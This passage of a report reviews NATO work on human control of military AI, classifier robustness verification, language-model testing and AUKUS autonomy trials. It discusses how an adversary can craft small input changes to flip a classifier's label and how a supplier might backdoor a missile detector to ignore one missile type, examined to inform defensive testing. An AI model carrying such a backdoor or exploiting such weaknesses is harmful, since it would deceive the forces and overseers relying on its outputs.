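HFM-330 worked for about four years. Its working description of control is the familiar one, in which people make informed, timely choices to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't, immediately or later. The description covers older planning and search programs as well as deep learning and generative models. The group's report, NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, further divides control by when people exercise it, who exercises it and how directly.

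One of the group's scenarios involves an armed ground robot in a tunnel. In an imagined mission of that kind, a platoon has to search a 300-metre tunnel where fighters may be hiding and local people may be sheltering. The robot moves at one metre a second and loses radio contact after 80 metres, where the tunnel bends.

| Decision point | Who decides | Form of control |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use an armed robot here | Company commander | Prior, indirect |
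| How far it may go, for how long, and whether it may ever fire without contact | Platoon commander, with legal advice | Prior, direct |
| Whether it goes past the bend | Operator | Live, direct |
| What it does when it meets someone out of contact | Nobody live; the limits set earlier apply | Prior |
| Whether to send it back in after it returns | Operator and platoon commander | Live, direct |
| Whether to change the limits or the software | Commanders and developers | Prior control of the next mission |

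Live control, which HFM-330 calls real-time control, requires a working link and a person who understands the scene. Once the robot passes the bend, only prior control is left. The robot takes seven minutes and 20 seconds to travel the 220 metres to the far end and return to the bend, and the platoon commander has to predict what may happen in the tunnel during that time. If the chance that a civilian enters is 1 per cent in any minute, it is about 7 per cent over the whole unsupervised period. Allowing the robot only 30 metres past the bend would cut that period to one minute and the chance to 1 per cent, but most of the tunnel would go unsearched. A cable or a chain of radio relays would restore live control but slow the mission.

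Boardman and McNeish connect this to design. One requirement they quote from HFM-330's draft is that a system must give trained people the information they need to understand the likely future situation while it acts unsupervised. Before choosing a limit, the platoon commander should therefore see an estimate of how long the robot will be out of contact. Prior control also works only if people have thought about the moral and legal situations that could arise, so the platoon has to make rules for the wounded fighter and the child before the robot sets off.

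At least five people share control in this mission, an arrangement HFM-330 calls distributed control. This is realistic, since no single person in an army chooses the training data, the rules of engagement and the moment to launch. It also makes blame harder to assign. If the robot shoots a civilian, the operator can point to the limits, the commander to the lawyer's advice, and the lawyer to the developers' test results.

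Direct control changes what the machine does, while indirect control changes its effects by other means, such as keeping it out of a crowded district or choosing who may operate it. Indirect control can be stronger. For example, a company commander who refuses to send an armed robot into a tunnel with families inside prevents the harm without knowing anything about the robot's software.

Boardman and McNeish also report an argument by the philosopher Steven Umbrello that control over design is more stringent than control during use. An operator who can intervene may not understand why a system behaves as it does, so the power to intervene may be of little use. This is a good objection to relying on a stop button. But designers know even less than operators about the particular tunnel, so a limit they chose years earlier may suit none of the tunnels that soldiers search.

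### The bowtie model and the 17 methods

In its press release on the report, NATO acknowledges that there is broad agreement that human control is necessary on future battlefields but that views differ on what it means in practice, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*. The group argues that control is part of a complex socio-technical system and shouldn't be treated as a simple attribute of a machine.

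Its "bowtie" model has levels that run from a single AI system to society. For the tunnel mission, the concerns range from whether the operator can stop this robot to whether legislators and citizens can find out what armed robots have done and change the rules. The levels affect one another, since a government's rule limits what a platoon commander may allow, and a report of a bad mission may lead to a change in the rule.

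The group also put forward 17 possible methods for achieving control. Nordic Defence Sector gives the range of these methods but does not list them. Boardman and McNeish, who drew on a draft of the group's report, describe a number of ways to exercise or check control. They use a grid by Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues, which sorts these by layer and by time. Some of their examples are:

| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
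|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Legal review of new weapons; national AI policy | Rules of engagement; legal advice to commanders | Review of whether the policy worked |
| Socio-technical | Training; deciding which tasks go to people | Recording who is responsible for which effects | Analysis of serious incidents |
| Technical | Requirements; review of training data | Limits for a particular mission; quick retests after changes | Retraining on data from the mission |

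Most of these are familiar military or engineering practices. The new part is asking whether each one helps a person make an informed choice in time. Four of them give an evaluator something to measure.

The first is function allocation, in which designers list every step of a task and decide whether a person or a machine does it. They can measure how long each step takes, what information it requires, and how often one person has to do two steps at once. For the tunnel robot, the analysis might show that just before the bend the operator has to steer, watch for booby traps and check the robot's labels at the same time. A designer could then move the steering to software. The method is good at finding overload, but only in the steps that designers list.

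A second is a system requirement with an acceptance test. Boardman and McNeish expect many such tests to measure how both users and the system perform in a live or simulated task. A test could measure the share of trained operators who notice, before the bend, that the robot has mistaken a civilian for a fighter. An evaluator can compare two screen designs by running the same test on both.

Mission limits, or "bounding", need two tests, because a robot can perfectly obey a badly chosen limit. The first checks whether the robot stays inside the permitted area and time, which engineers can measure thousands of times in simulation. The second checks whether commanders choose sensible limits, which requires giving a group of them the same map and intelligence and then playing out events they didn't expect.

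The fourth is the debrief, in which units report errors, near misses and moments when they lost control. An analyst can track the number of reports per hundred missions, which should rise when a model is used in a new kind of place. A low number from one unit could mean that its equipment works well or that its commander makes people afraid to report. Boardman and McNeish list an organisational culture that supports reporting among the conditions for control for this reason.

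Van der Waa and colleagues' experiment provides evidence about team designs, and human-factors specialists have used task analysis for decades. The requirements HFM-330 drafted are examples, and Boardman and McNeish report no trial of them with operators. They think significant further work is needed to develop specific methods and good practice. Adopting the whole set now would mean relying largely on expert judgement that the parts together provide human control.

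### Critics who find the term too vague

Most people who work on military AI agree with the phrase "meaningful human control", and critics suspect this is because it commits them to little. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, argues that its usefulness for policy and law is limited because nobody has made clear what it includes. Several states have raised the same concern in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Boardman and McNeish illustrate the confusion with a list of terms in circulation. Five modifiers ("meaningful", "appropriate", "context appropriate", "sufficient" and "substantive") can each be combined with nine nouns, including "control", "judgment" and "supervision", to make 45 phrases, each of which could reasonably be given a different meaning.

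Kwik thinks the idea can be repaired. His framework has five elements: awareness, weaponeering (matching a weapon and its settings to a target), control of the context, predictability and accountability. He starts from the operator's knowledge of the weapon. The elements support one another, since understanding the weapon and its surroundings makes its behaviour more predictable, as does limiting where it operates. The main difference from the six NATO dimensions is accountability. Those dimensions list what a person needs in order to act, so someone could have all six even if nobody had decided who is accountable for the result.

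HFM-330 answered the charge of vagueness with draft requirements for each dimension. The answer is only partial, because Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as a statement that is unambiguous and can be tested or measured. A bracketed placeholder such as "[sufficient time]" doesn't meet that definition until a project replaces it with a number, and agreeing on that number is the difficult part.

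Suppose the team for the tunnel robot times trained operators as they check a label at the last point of radio contact, and the checks take 30 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of eight seconds. If the requirement allows 30 seconds, about half the checks will not finish. If the times follow a normal distribution, 95 per cent of checks will finish within 30 + 1.645 × 8 seconds, or about 43 seconds. The team could therefore require the robot to wait 43 seconds at the bend and turn back if nobody answers. Real reaction times usually include a few very slow ones, so it would be safer to set the wait at the time within which 95 per cent of the measured checks finished than to use the formula.

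This requirement is precise enough to test whether a contractor has met it. The figure of 95 per cent is still a choice about how often an operator may be too late, and the six dimensions give no guidance on that choice. Designers can therefore work with the concept, contrary to what critics claim, but the critics are right that two nations could both claim meaningful human control and accept very different risks.

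### What would count as having no control

On the socio-technical view, control belongs to the whole arrangement of people, machines, training and law, so an official can answer every failure by pointing to a safeguard elsewhere. The official could say that the operator had only three seconds but the commander had approved the zone, or that the commander had a bad map but lawyers had reviewed the weapon. A claim of control that no evidence could contradict would be useless for assurance, so the view needs to specify clearly what would count as a lack of control.

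HFM-330's working description suggests testing for human control by asking whether anyone, at any stage, had the information, time and power to prevent a particular harmful effect. If nobody did, control was absent, regardless of how many people had signed off.

Suppose the robot in the tunnel shoots a man asleep in a side chamber. The commander could not have known about the chamber because it wasn't on the map, and the operator had no radio link. Months earlier, a tester had noticed that the training pictures included nobody lying down, but had no authority to delay the robot. By this standard the army had no control over the shooting, although it had a commander, an operator, a tester and a legal review. If the tester could have stopped the project but chose not to, the army had control and misused it. The remedy in the first case is to change someone's authority, and in the second it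 is probably to change the person or the training.

Measuring control before an accident is harder, but testers can do it for a live operator. They could give the operator 100 recommendations in a simulator, having made ten of them wrong on purpose, and then subtract the share of good recommendations the operator rejects from the share of bad ones:

- An operator who approves everything scores 0 − 0 = 0.
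- An operator who rejects every fifth recommendation, regardless of its quality, scores 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.
- An operator who rejects eight of the ten bad ones and nine of the 90 good ones scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

The second operator looks more active than the first but has no informed influence on the outcome. Both have what Boardman and McNeish call nominal control. A log that records only how often people overrule the machine would not show this.

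Ten planted errors are too few for a reliable score, because an operator who catches eight of them might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. People also look harder in a test where one recommendation in ten is wrong than on a night watch where one in a thousand is, so the score will tend to overstate how well they detect errors in service.

Evaluators could test a form of prior control, such as the 30-metre rule, by running the same simulated missions with and without it and comparing the number of harmful outcomes. They cannot do this higher up the bowtie, because nobody can remove international law from an army to create a control group. They can therefore measure control at the lower levels, at least roughly, but have to judge it at the upper levels from records and argument. The commander's limit and the tester's authority both change what the robot does,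 and neither is a property of its software, so the central claim still holds as a description, but it is a much weaker basis for certifying control as a whole.

### Certifying a team

A recurring concern at the Berlin workshop was that authorities certify machines when they should certify human-machine teams. In the case of the air-base operator with three seconds per drone, the interceptor might pass every technical test and the operator might be well qualified, yet together they might still approve every mistake.

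Aviation offers a partial precedent, since airline pilots need a separate qualification for each type of aircraft. If AI were treated the same way, a force with 40 operators and five software versions would have 200 possible pairs to test, and each retraining of the software would add 40 more. A regulator would more likely test a sample of operators with each version. By the same arithmetic as for the boat's dummy mines, if 29 randomly chosen operators all reach the standard, the regulator can be about 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of all operators would. A small navy may not be able to find 29 qualified operators for one prototype. If the test uses the manufacturer's own staff, or the military advisers who helped to design the system, the sample isn't random and the calculation doesn't apply.

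A certificate for one team is also little evidence of how several teams will work together. Boardman and McNeish warn that people may control each system individually and still lose control of the combination. For example, a soldier might switch on a jammer to stop enemy drones and cut the radio link to a friendly armed robot a kilometre away. The robot then follows its rule for lost contact and drives back through a village. Both operators had control of their own machines, but neither chose this result. Finding the fault would require testing the jammer and the robot together, and in an alliance they may belong to different nations.

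### When the enemy attacks the person's judgement

HFM-377, the panel's symposium on information warfare, took place while HFM-330's report was still in draft. It dealt with adversaries who target the human in a human-machine team. False messages and faked images directly attack one of the six dimensions of human control, the person's understanding of the situation. A commander with plenty of time, a working veto and a good knowledge of the software can still make the wrong choice if the picture of the battlefield is false. The dimensions measure control on the assumption that nobody is deceiving the operator, so a test of control in information warfare has to include someone who is trying to do so.

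In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a paper for the symposium, Chiou and Lee argue that more capable and interactive AI challenges the usual model, in which a person supervises a high-performing machine that does a well-defined task. An analyst who spends an hour discussing rumours with a chatbot is not supervising it in that sense. The chatbot's answers influence what the analyst believes, and the analyst's questions influence its next answers, so it is hard to say when one is clearly checking the other.

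The NATO STO summary of the event calls for robust metrics to evaluate human control and for joint work by industry, researchers and governments. It also records a concern that human factors will be "the first victim of speed (again)". The metrics were therefore still missing after at least five years of NATO work on control. Boardman and McNeish expect that forces in the field will also have to work under time pressure, reassessing human control quickly as an operation changes. They think this will be challenging, but do not say who would do it or what would happen to the mission in the meantime.

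## NATO studies of robustness, explainability and verification

HFM-330 and the groups before it studied the people who work with a machine. Other STO groups, mostly under the Information Systems Technology panel, have studied the machine's learned model and how to check it before use. These groups have published less, and much of their public work consists of surveys and research plans, with few measurements.

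### Why military models are harder to check

Military developers often lack labelled examples. Synthetic aperture radar, for instance, builds a picture of the ground from echoes collected by a moving aircraft or satellite, so it works at night and through cloud. Few people can tell from such a picture whether a bright smudge is a tank or a lorry, and a reliable label usually requires a record of what was parked there. Collecting and labelling enough pictures is prohibitively expensive, according to *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, a summary from DSIAC, a US defence information centre. Developers therefore simulate pictures, and the training data then include the simulation's assumptions.

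Unlike natural conditions such as silt, an adversary can deliberately adapt to a classifier. An enemy who learns that the classifier relies on a mine's shadow can lay mines that cast a different one, and earlier test results may then no longer apply.

Secrecy makes the shortage worse. If five allied navies each have 60 pictures of a new mine and none will share them, a navy whose classifier finds the mine in all 60 can rule out a miss rate above about 5 per cent, by the same calculation as for the boat's dummy mines. If all five tested the same classifier on their own pictures and exchanged only the scores, finding the mine in all 300 would rule out a miss rate above about 1 per cent. Each navy would keep its pictures, although its score might still reveal that it had photographed the mine.

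The last difficulty is that forces buy models from companies that may not show how they trained them. This was a main concern of de Marchi, Sharp and colleagues (2021), who ask whether a supplier could train a missile detector to ignore one type of missile, and whether the model would be too large and complex for the buyer to discover the manipulation. Their paper, *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare*, won the best-paper award at IST-190, an STO symposium on AI in hybrid operations, which mix open force with covert means such as cyberattacks and false information.

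### The task group on robustness and accountability

De Marchi and colleagues complained that many researchers study how to manipulate machine-learning systems and too few study how to build robust ones. Their abstract outlines what a research task group would study, including safer ways to train models and the documents a customer should demand from a supplier, but reports no experiment. The group appears to be IST-169, which studied the robustness and accountability of machine learning.

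IST-169's final report is hard to trace. None of the 34 technical reports in NATO STO's book of abstracts for 2023 comes from the group (NATO STO, 2024). It may have reported in another year or to a restricted audience. Even the *NATO Chief Scientist Report* (NATO STO, 2022), a review of the organisation's AI research from 2010 to 2021, carries a notice limiting its supply to NATO, member governments, their contractors and other approved readers.

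The closest report on the 2023 list is IST-164's, on securing uncrewed vehicles. Its framework links risks to a mission, a vehicle and its components, and includes catalogues of assets, threats and security measures. The framework covers cyber risks to single, medium-sized vehicles with basic automated navigation. The group left a more comprehensive approach to verification and validation for future work. A team could therefore use the framework to find weak points in a vehicle, but not to measure how well its classifier resists an attack.

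### When a label counts as robust

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, use "robustness" in its usual broad sense. Researchers who want to prove something need a narrower definition. A classifier *f* is robust at an input *x*, within a distance ε, if it gives the same label to every input that close to *x*:

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a distance that the tester has to choose. A common choice is the largest change to any single pixel.

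A toy version of the mine classifier shows how this works. It uses two measurements, each between 0 and 1: the sharpness of an object's shadow and the roundness of its outline. It computes a score and labels the object "mine" if the score is above zero:

score = 4 × sharpness + 2 × roundness − 3

An object with a sharpness of 0.6 and a roundness of 0.5 scores 2.4 + 1.0 − 3 = 0.4, so it is labelled "mine". If each measurement can change by at most ε, the score can fall by at most 6ε, which happens when both measurements fall by ε. With ε = 0.05, the lowest possible score is 0.1, so the label is robust. With ε = 0.1, the score can fall to −0.2, which changes the label to "rock". The label is robust for ε below 0.4 / 6, or about 0.067.

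Real pictures have thousands of pixels, which makes deliberate changes far more damaging than random ones. Suppose a classifier gives each pixel of a 10,000-pixel picture a weight of plus or minus 0.01. If every pixel changes by 0.01, up or down at random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.01. If an adversary chooses the direction for each pixel, the changes add up and the score moves by 1, a hundred times as far. A classifier can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail against an enemy who has a copy of the model.

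The definition requires only that the label stay the same, so the label can be wrong. A program that labels everything a rock is perfectly robust at any distance. The back door that worried de Marchi and colleagues would also count as robust, because a detector trained to ignore one missile would ignore every slightly altered picture of it. Testers therefore usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs whose label is both correct and stable. This measure would expose the back door only if the buyer had pictures of that missile.

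Silt changes most of the pixels in a picture by a large amount, so an ε large enough to include it probably also includes pictures of real rocks. No classifier could or should give the same label to all the pictures within that distance.

### Which measures work on large models

| Measure | What the tester does | What the result supports | Use on large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption test | Adds blur, noise or simulated silt and counts the errors | Average performance under those changes | Easy |
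| Attack test | Searches for a small change that flips the label | An upper limit on robust accuracy | Possible, at a cost |
| Exact proof | Checks every possible input within ε | A definite yes or no | Small networks only |
| Bounding | Works out the range each layer's output could take | Sometimes a proof, otherwise no answer | Limited, because the ranges become too wide |
| Randomised smoothing | Takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input | A guarantee with a small chance of error | Possible, but needs many runs |

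Attack tests give an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test pictures correctly. If an attack flips 200 of those labels, robust accuracy is at most 75 per cent. If a verifier then proves that 700 of the correct labels are stable, robust accuracy is at least 70 per cent. Whether the other 50 are stable is unknown. A supplier who ran only a weak attack that flipped 20 labels could truthfully report 93 per cent accuracy under that attack.

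Exact proof takes so much computation because the verifier may have to consider a huge number of cases. A common type of artificial neuron passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into zero. If a small change to the picture could make a neuron's input either positive or negative, the verifier may have to consider both possibilities. With 50 such neurons there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. Good search methods avoid checking most of them, but a large network can have millions of neurons.

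Bounding is quicker because it treats quantities separately, but this also makes it imprecise. If *a* and *b* both equal the same input, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then *a* − *b* is always zero. Bounding *a* and *b* separately shows only that *a* − *b* lies between −0.2 and 0.2. These errors build up from layer to layer, until the method can no longer rule out an impossible change of label.

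Randomised smoothing does not require looking inside the network. The tester adds random noise to thousands of copies of a picture and takes the label the network gives most often. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, and the network would label 99 per cent of noisy copies "mine", the majority label stays the same for any change to the picture of total size below 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. Total size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, a change of that size alters each one by less than 0.006, which the eye would barely notice. The guarantee covers only the voting version of the classifier, which has to process each picture thousands of times and may be too slow for a small computer on a boat.

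Standards bodies have addressed some of this work since 2021. In 2023, ISO and IEC published a method for assessing neural networks with formal proofs, and they have drafted a companion part on statistical methods. A shared method would help allies compare results, but it does not set how much robustness a navy should require.

Defences against attacks have multiplied too. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems* (Brink, van Stijn and colleagues, 2024), a literature survey for TNO, is useful for choosing which defences to try. A team would still have to attack its own model with the defence switched on, since a defence reported to work on photographs may not work on sonar or radar.

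### Recognising targets in radar images

The ε definition also fits radar images poorly. A vehicle's bright spots come from flat surfaces and corners that reflect the beam back, and they can shift or vanish when the vehicle turns by a few degrees. Many pixels then change, even though a person would say it is the same vehicle. A useful test for radar therefore has to turn the vehicle as well as disturb the pixels.

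The number of pictures this requires grows quickly. Ten types of vehicle at 72 headings (one every five degrees) and three radar angles make 2,160 combinations. At 60 pictures each, enough to rule out a miss rate above about 5 per cent in each combination, testers would need 129,600 pictures, and more to cover camouflage, mud or open hatches. One recent public collection has more than 190,000 radar pictures, ten times as many as earlier ones, but a force would still have to check whether it includes the vehicles and radars that matter to it.

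The SAMPLE dataset, an American project outside the STO, helps developers measure how much accuracy they lose by training on simulated radar images. It pairs simulated images with real measurements of the same kinds of vehicle. A developer can train one model on the simulated images and another on the real ones, then test both on real images that neither has seen. If, hypothetically, the first model got 80 per cent right and the second 95, the 15-point gap would be the accuracy lost to the simulation's assumptions for those vehicles.

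The STO's own group on recognising targets in radar images, SET-283, does not appear to have published comparable figures. The 2023 list of technical reports does not include any from the group.

### Explaining a label afterwards

De Marchi and colleagues treat accountability as a problem of record-keeping. They want a system to document each decision when it is made, so that an investigator can later check whether it was right given the information available at the time. They consider the usual output, a bare label that the user can "take or leave", inadequate. They also expect that documentation for more complex systems will eventually exceed what people can follow.

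For the mine-hunting boat, a minimal record would contain the picture, the version of the classifier, its score and the operator's response. An investigator could run the same picture through the same version and confirm that it produced the label "rock", but could not tell from this why it did.

One simple way to look for the reason behind a label is to cover parts of the picture and see how the score changes. If the classifier gives a mine a score of 0.9, and the score falls to 0.3 with the shadow covered but only to 0.85 with the casing covered, the label depends mostly on the shadow. But the score may fall simply because a picture with a grey patch is unlike the training data, so testers should also cover areas of empty seabed to measure the effect of the patch itself.

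Such explanations may not help an operator. The healthcare professionals in TNO's triage experiment made little use of them under time pressure. None of the STO's report titles for 2023 mentions explainability. DARPA has funded much larger experiments on explanations and on attacks.

### Checking language models

NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 opens with generative AI, which produces text, code, images and sound. The STO held a meeting on military uses of this technology, IST-HFM-225, in Wachtberg, Germany. Messier 42, a company that took part, describes the meeting in *Rethinking Trust* (2025). The company presented secure ways to deploy generative AI, alongside people from the US Navy office that buys command and communication systems. *Rethinking Trust* emphasises protecting the chain of command and isolating workloads, which means running the model so that it cannot reach other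 systems.

This is a vendor's view of its own subject, and the meeting's conclusions on verification do not appear to be public. Isolation limits the damage that a compromised model can do, but it does not help a staff officer judge whether the model's summary of an intelligence report is correct.

The ε definition works poorly for text. "Hold fire until the convoy has passed" and "Hold fire after the convoy has passed" differ by one word but give opposite orders, while two long sentences with almost no words in common can mean the same thing. A tester therefore wants a language model's answer to stay the same when only the wording changes and to change when the meaning does. No simple measure of distance between sentences captures this difference, so people have to write or check the test cases.

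Suppose testers rewrite each of 200 reports in five ways and ask the model the same factual question about every version. If it answers 95 per cent of versions correctly and its errors are independent, it will get all five versions right for only 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, of the reports. If its errors cluster on a few difficult reports, the share will be higher, and the testers will know which kinds of report the model should not be used for. They should also include versions in which a small change reverses the meaning, such as replacing "until" with "after", because a model that ignores small words would appear consistent in the first test.

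Another STO task group, SAS-SCI-207, aims to create a standard framework for assessing language models in defence, with both qualitative and quantitative evaluation, according to the Belgian Royal Military Academy's *NATO STO RTG SAS-SCI-207*. If it succeeds, allies could at least assess competing products in the same way.

### From research to NATO policy

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability, the principle closest to this research, commits NATO to "explicit, well-defined use cases" for each application and to testing its safety, security and robustness within them throughout its life. Explainability means that applications should be "appropriately understandable", but projects are left to decide what is appropriate.

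The limit to defined uses is sensible, because robustness has no meaning without a stated range of conditions. But a boat certified only for clear water would need a rule for what to do in other conditions. The principle of governability, which includes the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, might supply that rule, but it sets no threshold for when the boat must stop.

NATO, its member nations or both may carry out verification and certification. Member nations own most of the alliance's equipment, so a German ship might receive labels from a classifier that only Dutch officials had tested. The Germans would need the Dutch test conditions and results to know whether the certificate covered their waters.

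NATO made its Data and AI Review Board responsible for putting the principles into practice. In early 2023 the board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which NATO expected by the end of that year. As of October 2026 the standard does not appear to be public, and its status is unclear. Slides by NATO (2024) put building trust with the public, innovators and users first among the board's roles. A certificate would justify that trust only if suppliers had to pass demanding tests to get one.

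The revised strategy calls for an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) describes this as much more detailed and directive than the brief suggestions of 2021. The STO already had exploratory teams for AI adoption and AI security under its Information Systems Technology panel, according to MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government. Tien Pham, a MITRE specialist who sits on the panel, complained of "not enough coherent voices from policymakers, AI developers, and end users".

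The European Defence Agency, the EU's body for defence cooperation, goes into more engineering detail than NATO's principles. Its working group on trustworthy AI produced a white paper (European Defence Agency, 2025) on standards, acquisition, risk assessment and the engineering life cycle, covering both learned models and systems built from explicit rules. In one annex, the agency warns that adversarial attacks can undermine deep learning in military use. In another, it defines properties and suggests measures for some of them, using the international standard on AI terms as its reference for robustness. A supplier could use this list in a test plan, but would have to choose the measures with care. For example, the agency proposes measuring repeatability by the standard deviation of repeated measurements. That standard deviation would be zero for a classifier that wrongly labels the same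 mine "rock" every time.

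## Joint trials by Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States

NATO's task groups mostly compare work that nations have done at home. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have also run their machines together in training areas. These trials could show how allied systems behave outside the laboratory, but the public can learn only from what the three governments measured and released.

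An evaluation measures how often a system succeeds under stated conditions, for example by recording that a detector found 57 of 60 vehicles in daylight from 300 metres up. An outsider can use this to judge whether the result would hold somewhere else, but cannot do so from a demonstration, which shows only that the system worked on one occasion.

| Trial | Place and date | What ran | Published figures | Type |
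|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Warrior | Jervis Bay, Australia, November 2018 | One control station, with real and simulated vehicles | Completion rate, response times, expert ratings | Partly an evaluation |
| First AUKUS trial | Upavon, England, April 2023 | Drones looking for military vehicles | Counts of people and organisations | Demonstration |
| TORVICE | Cultana, South Australia, September to October 2023 | Ground vehicles under electronic attack | "A large number of missions" | A test, reported without results |
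| Project Convergence | United States, February and March 2024 | Drones finding targets for simulated strikes | Counts of people | Demonstration |
| Maritime Big Play | Jervis Bay, 2024 | About 30 systems, including uncrewed boats | Counts of people and systems | Demonstration |

### One operator and 17 vehicles

Autonomous Warrior ran from 5 to 23 November 2018 at HMAS Creswell, a naval base on Jervis Bay, according to SLDinfo's *Autonomous Warrior 2018* (2019). The Australian Department of Defence said more than 40 companies showed their products there. The scientific part belonged to The Technical Cooperation Program, through which Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States share defence research.

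Australian Defence Magazine's *Autonomous Warrior gets underway at Jervis Bay* describes one scenario, in which a suspect fishing boat enters the bay and its crew throws weapons overboard during a chase. Uncrewed aircraft and boats follow the fishing boat, and underwater vehicles then find the weapons and read their serial numbers.

The scientists ran such scenarios through Allied IMPACT, the command prototype that later became the starting point for the second trial of the Australian ethics method. Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues (2019) report in *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* that it combined 22 components from 14 organisations across all five countries. One operator used it to manage 17 vehicles, only six of which were real.

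In six live trials, an experienced operator worked the station while seven military experts watched and rated it. In seven simulated trials, the experts worked the station themselves for an hour, with 35 tasks to do. On average, missions were more than 92 per cent complete. Operators took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder and 69 seconds to answer a commander's question, and more than 95 per cent of their answers were right.

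These are measured rates, but Pongracic and colleagues do not separate the live results from the simulated ones. If the completion figure counts tasks in the simulated hour, operators left up to three of the 35 undone, which would fit the remark that they dropped some lower-value tasks. A boat travelling at 30 knots covers about 1.5 kilometres in 100 seconds, so whether that response is fast enough depends on the sensors' range.

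The planned measures also included the accuracy of weapon engagements and how often vehicles broke the rules set for them, but the published results contain neither. They also contain no comparison with operators using older control stations. Six of the seven experts thought the system could reduce the number of people needed, and all seven thought it could speed up responses, but these are opinions. The group is so small that if one of the six changed their mind, agreement would fall from 86 to 71 per cent.

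The experts' ratings of trust varied. Pongracic and colleagues suggest that the system was immature, that the experts did not fully understand it, or both. If the system was immature, the experts who distrusted it were right and the engineers needed to improve it, but if the experts misunderstood a good system, they needed training. To tell which explanation is correct, researchers would need to measure how often the system was wrong as well as how much the experts trusted it.

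Britain brought its own control system, MAPLE, to the same event. Smith and Biggs say in *Securing interoperable and integrated command and control of unmanned systems* that the MAPLE demonstrator was not designed for operational use and that each supplier's staff had to run their own component. Success at Jervis Bay is therefore weak evidence of how well an ordinary ship's crew would manage the system.

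### Drones at Upavon

AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021. Its first pillar is a plan for Australia to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Its second covers other military technology, including AI and autonomy.

The first AI trial under the second pillar took place in April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield on Salisbury Plain. More than 70 people took part, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023). British Ghost drones and Australian CT220 drones flew in a swarm to detect and track military vehicles. The vehicles at the trial included a Challenger 2 tank, a hired self-propelled gun and an OT-90, an armoured vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc. During the trial, the teams added new targets to their models and shared the updated models with one another.

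The UK Ministry of Defence claimed world firsts in exchanging AI models between the three nations and in retraining models "in flight". "In flight" could mean that a drone trained its own model, or that people on the ground trained a new one while the drone stayed in the air, as British and American teams had done on Salisbury Plain four months earlier. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) says that the retraining happened "at the edge", meaning close to where the data come from, which could also describe either arrangement.

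The difference matters for assurance because people on the ground can test a new version before any aircraft uses it. A drone that retrained itself and used the result at once would leave no time for that testing.

The exchange was useful evidence that one country's model could run on another's aircraft. But neither government published how often the models found a vehicle, how often they confused one type with another, or how high and in what light the drones flew.

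### What sharing a model involves

A trained model is a file of numbers that one country can give to an ally without sharing the training pictures. To use it, the ally needs software that can read the file, a camera that takes pictures similar to those used in training, and the same definition of each label. If one army's "armoured vehicle" includes recovery trucks and the other's does not, some of the model's apparent mistakes will come from the different definitions.

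Britain and the United States had practised this before Australia joined. In a first demonstration under an agreement of December 2020, the two countries combined 15 algorithms and 12 datasets (Ripple, *US, UK research labs collaborate on autonomy, artificial intelligence*). They took a joint "toolbox" to a large American exercise in California in November 2022, and to Salisbury Plain in December. At the exercise, they collected data from uncrewed vehicles, labelled it and retrained the models on computers there (Defence Online, 2023). On Salisbury Plain, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the joint team retrained models at the ground station and updated the models on a swarm of British drones while they flew.

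Here is how that might work with three nations. An Australian drone films an OT-90 that a British drone's detector has never learned to recognise. The steps are:

1. The Australian drone sends its pictures to the ground station.
2. People mark the vehicle in each picture and name it.
3. American engineers add these pictures to the older ones and continue training the British detector.
4. The joint team tests the new version.
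5. The team loads it onto the British drone and keeps the old version in case the new one does badly.

At step four, the team has to repeat old tests as well as try the new target, because training adjusts the same numbers the detector uses to recognise everything else. Suppose the old detector found 190 of 200 tanks in a stored set of test pictures and none of 60 OT-90s, while the new one finds 57 of the OT-90s but only 176 of the tanks. The overall score rises from 73 to 90 per cent, but the number of missed tanks also rises from 10 to 24, which a team would overlook if it reported only the overall score.

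AFRL says the toolbox included a test and evaluation process to make sure the AI was "robust and trusted", and the Ministry of Defence says the teams at Upavon applied "test and evaluation processes". Neither lists the checks. A sensible set, following Dstl's advice to test again whenever data, algorithm or hardware changes, would be:

| What changed | What could go wrong | Check to repeat |
|---|---|---|
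| Training pictures | The model learns the field behind the vehicle | Find other examples of the vehicle in other places |
| The model's numbers | It forgets older targets | Rerun the stored tests and compare each target separately |
| The aircraft | A different camera, height or computer changes the labels | Test on that aircraft's hardware with its own pictures |
| The list of labels | More false alarms, or labels the operator does not know | Count alarms over empty ground; brief the operator |

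Retraining a model quickly is much easier than quickly showing that the retrained model is trustworthy. Rerunning the stored tests may take only minutes, but getting fresh evidence about the new target takes longer. Hundreds of pictures of one OT-90, like SMIRK's video frames, are far from independent trials, and the team also needs the best of them for training.

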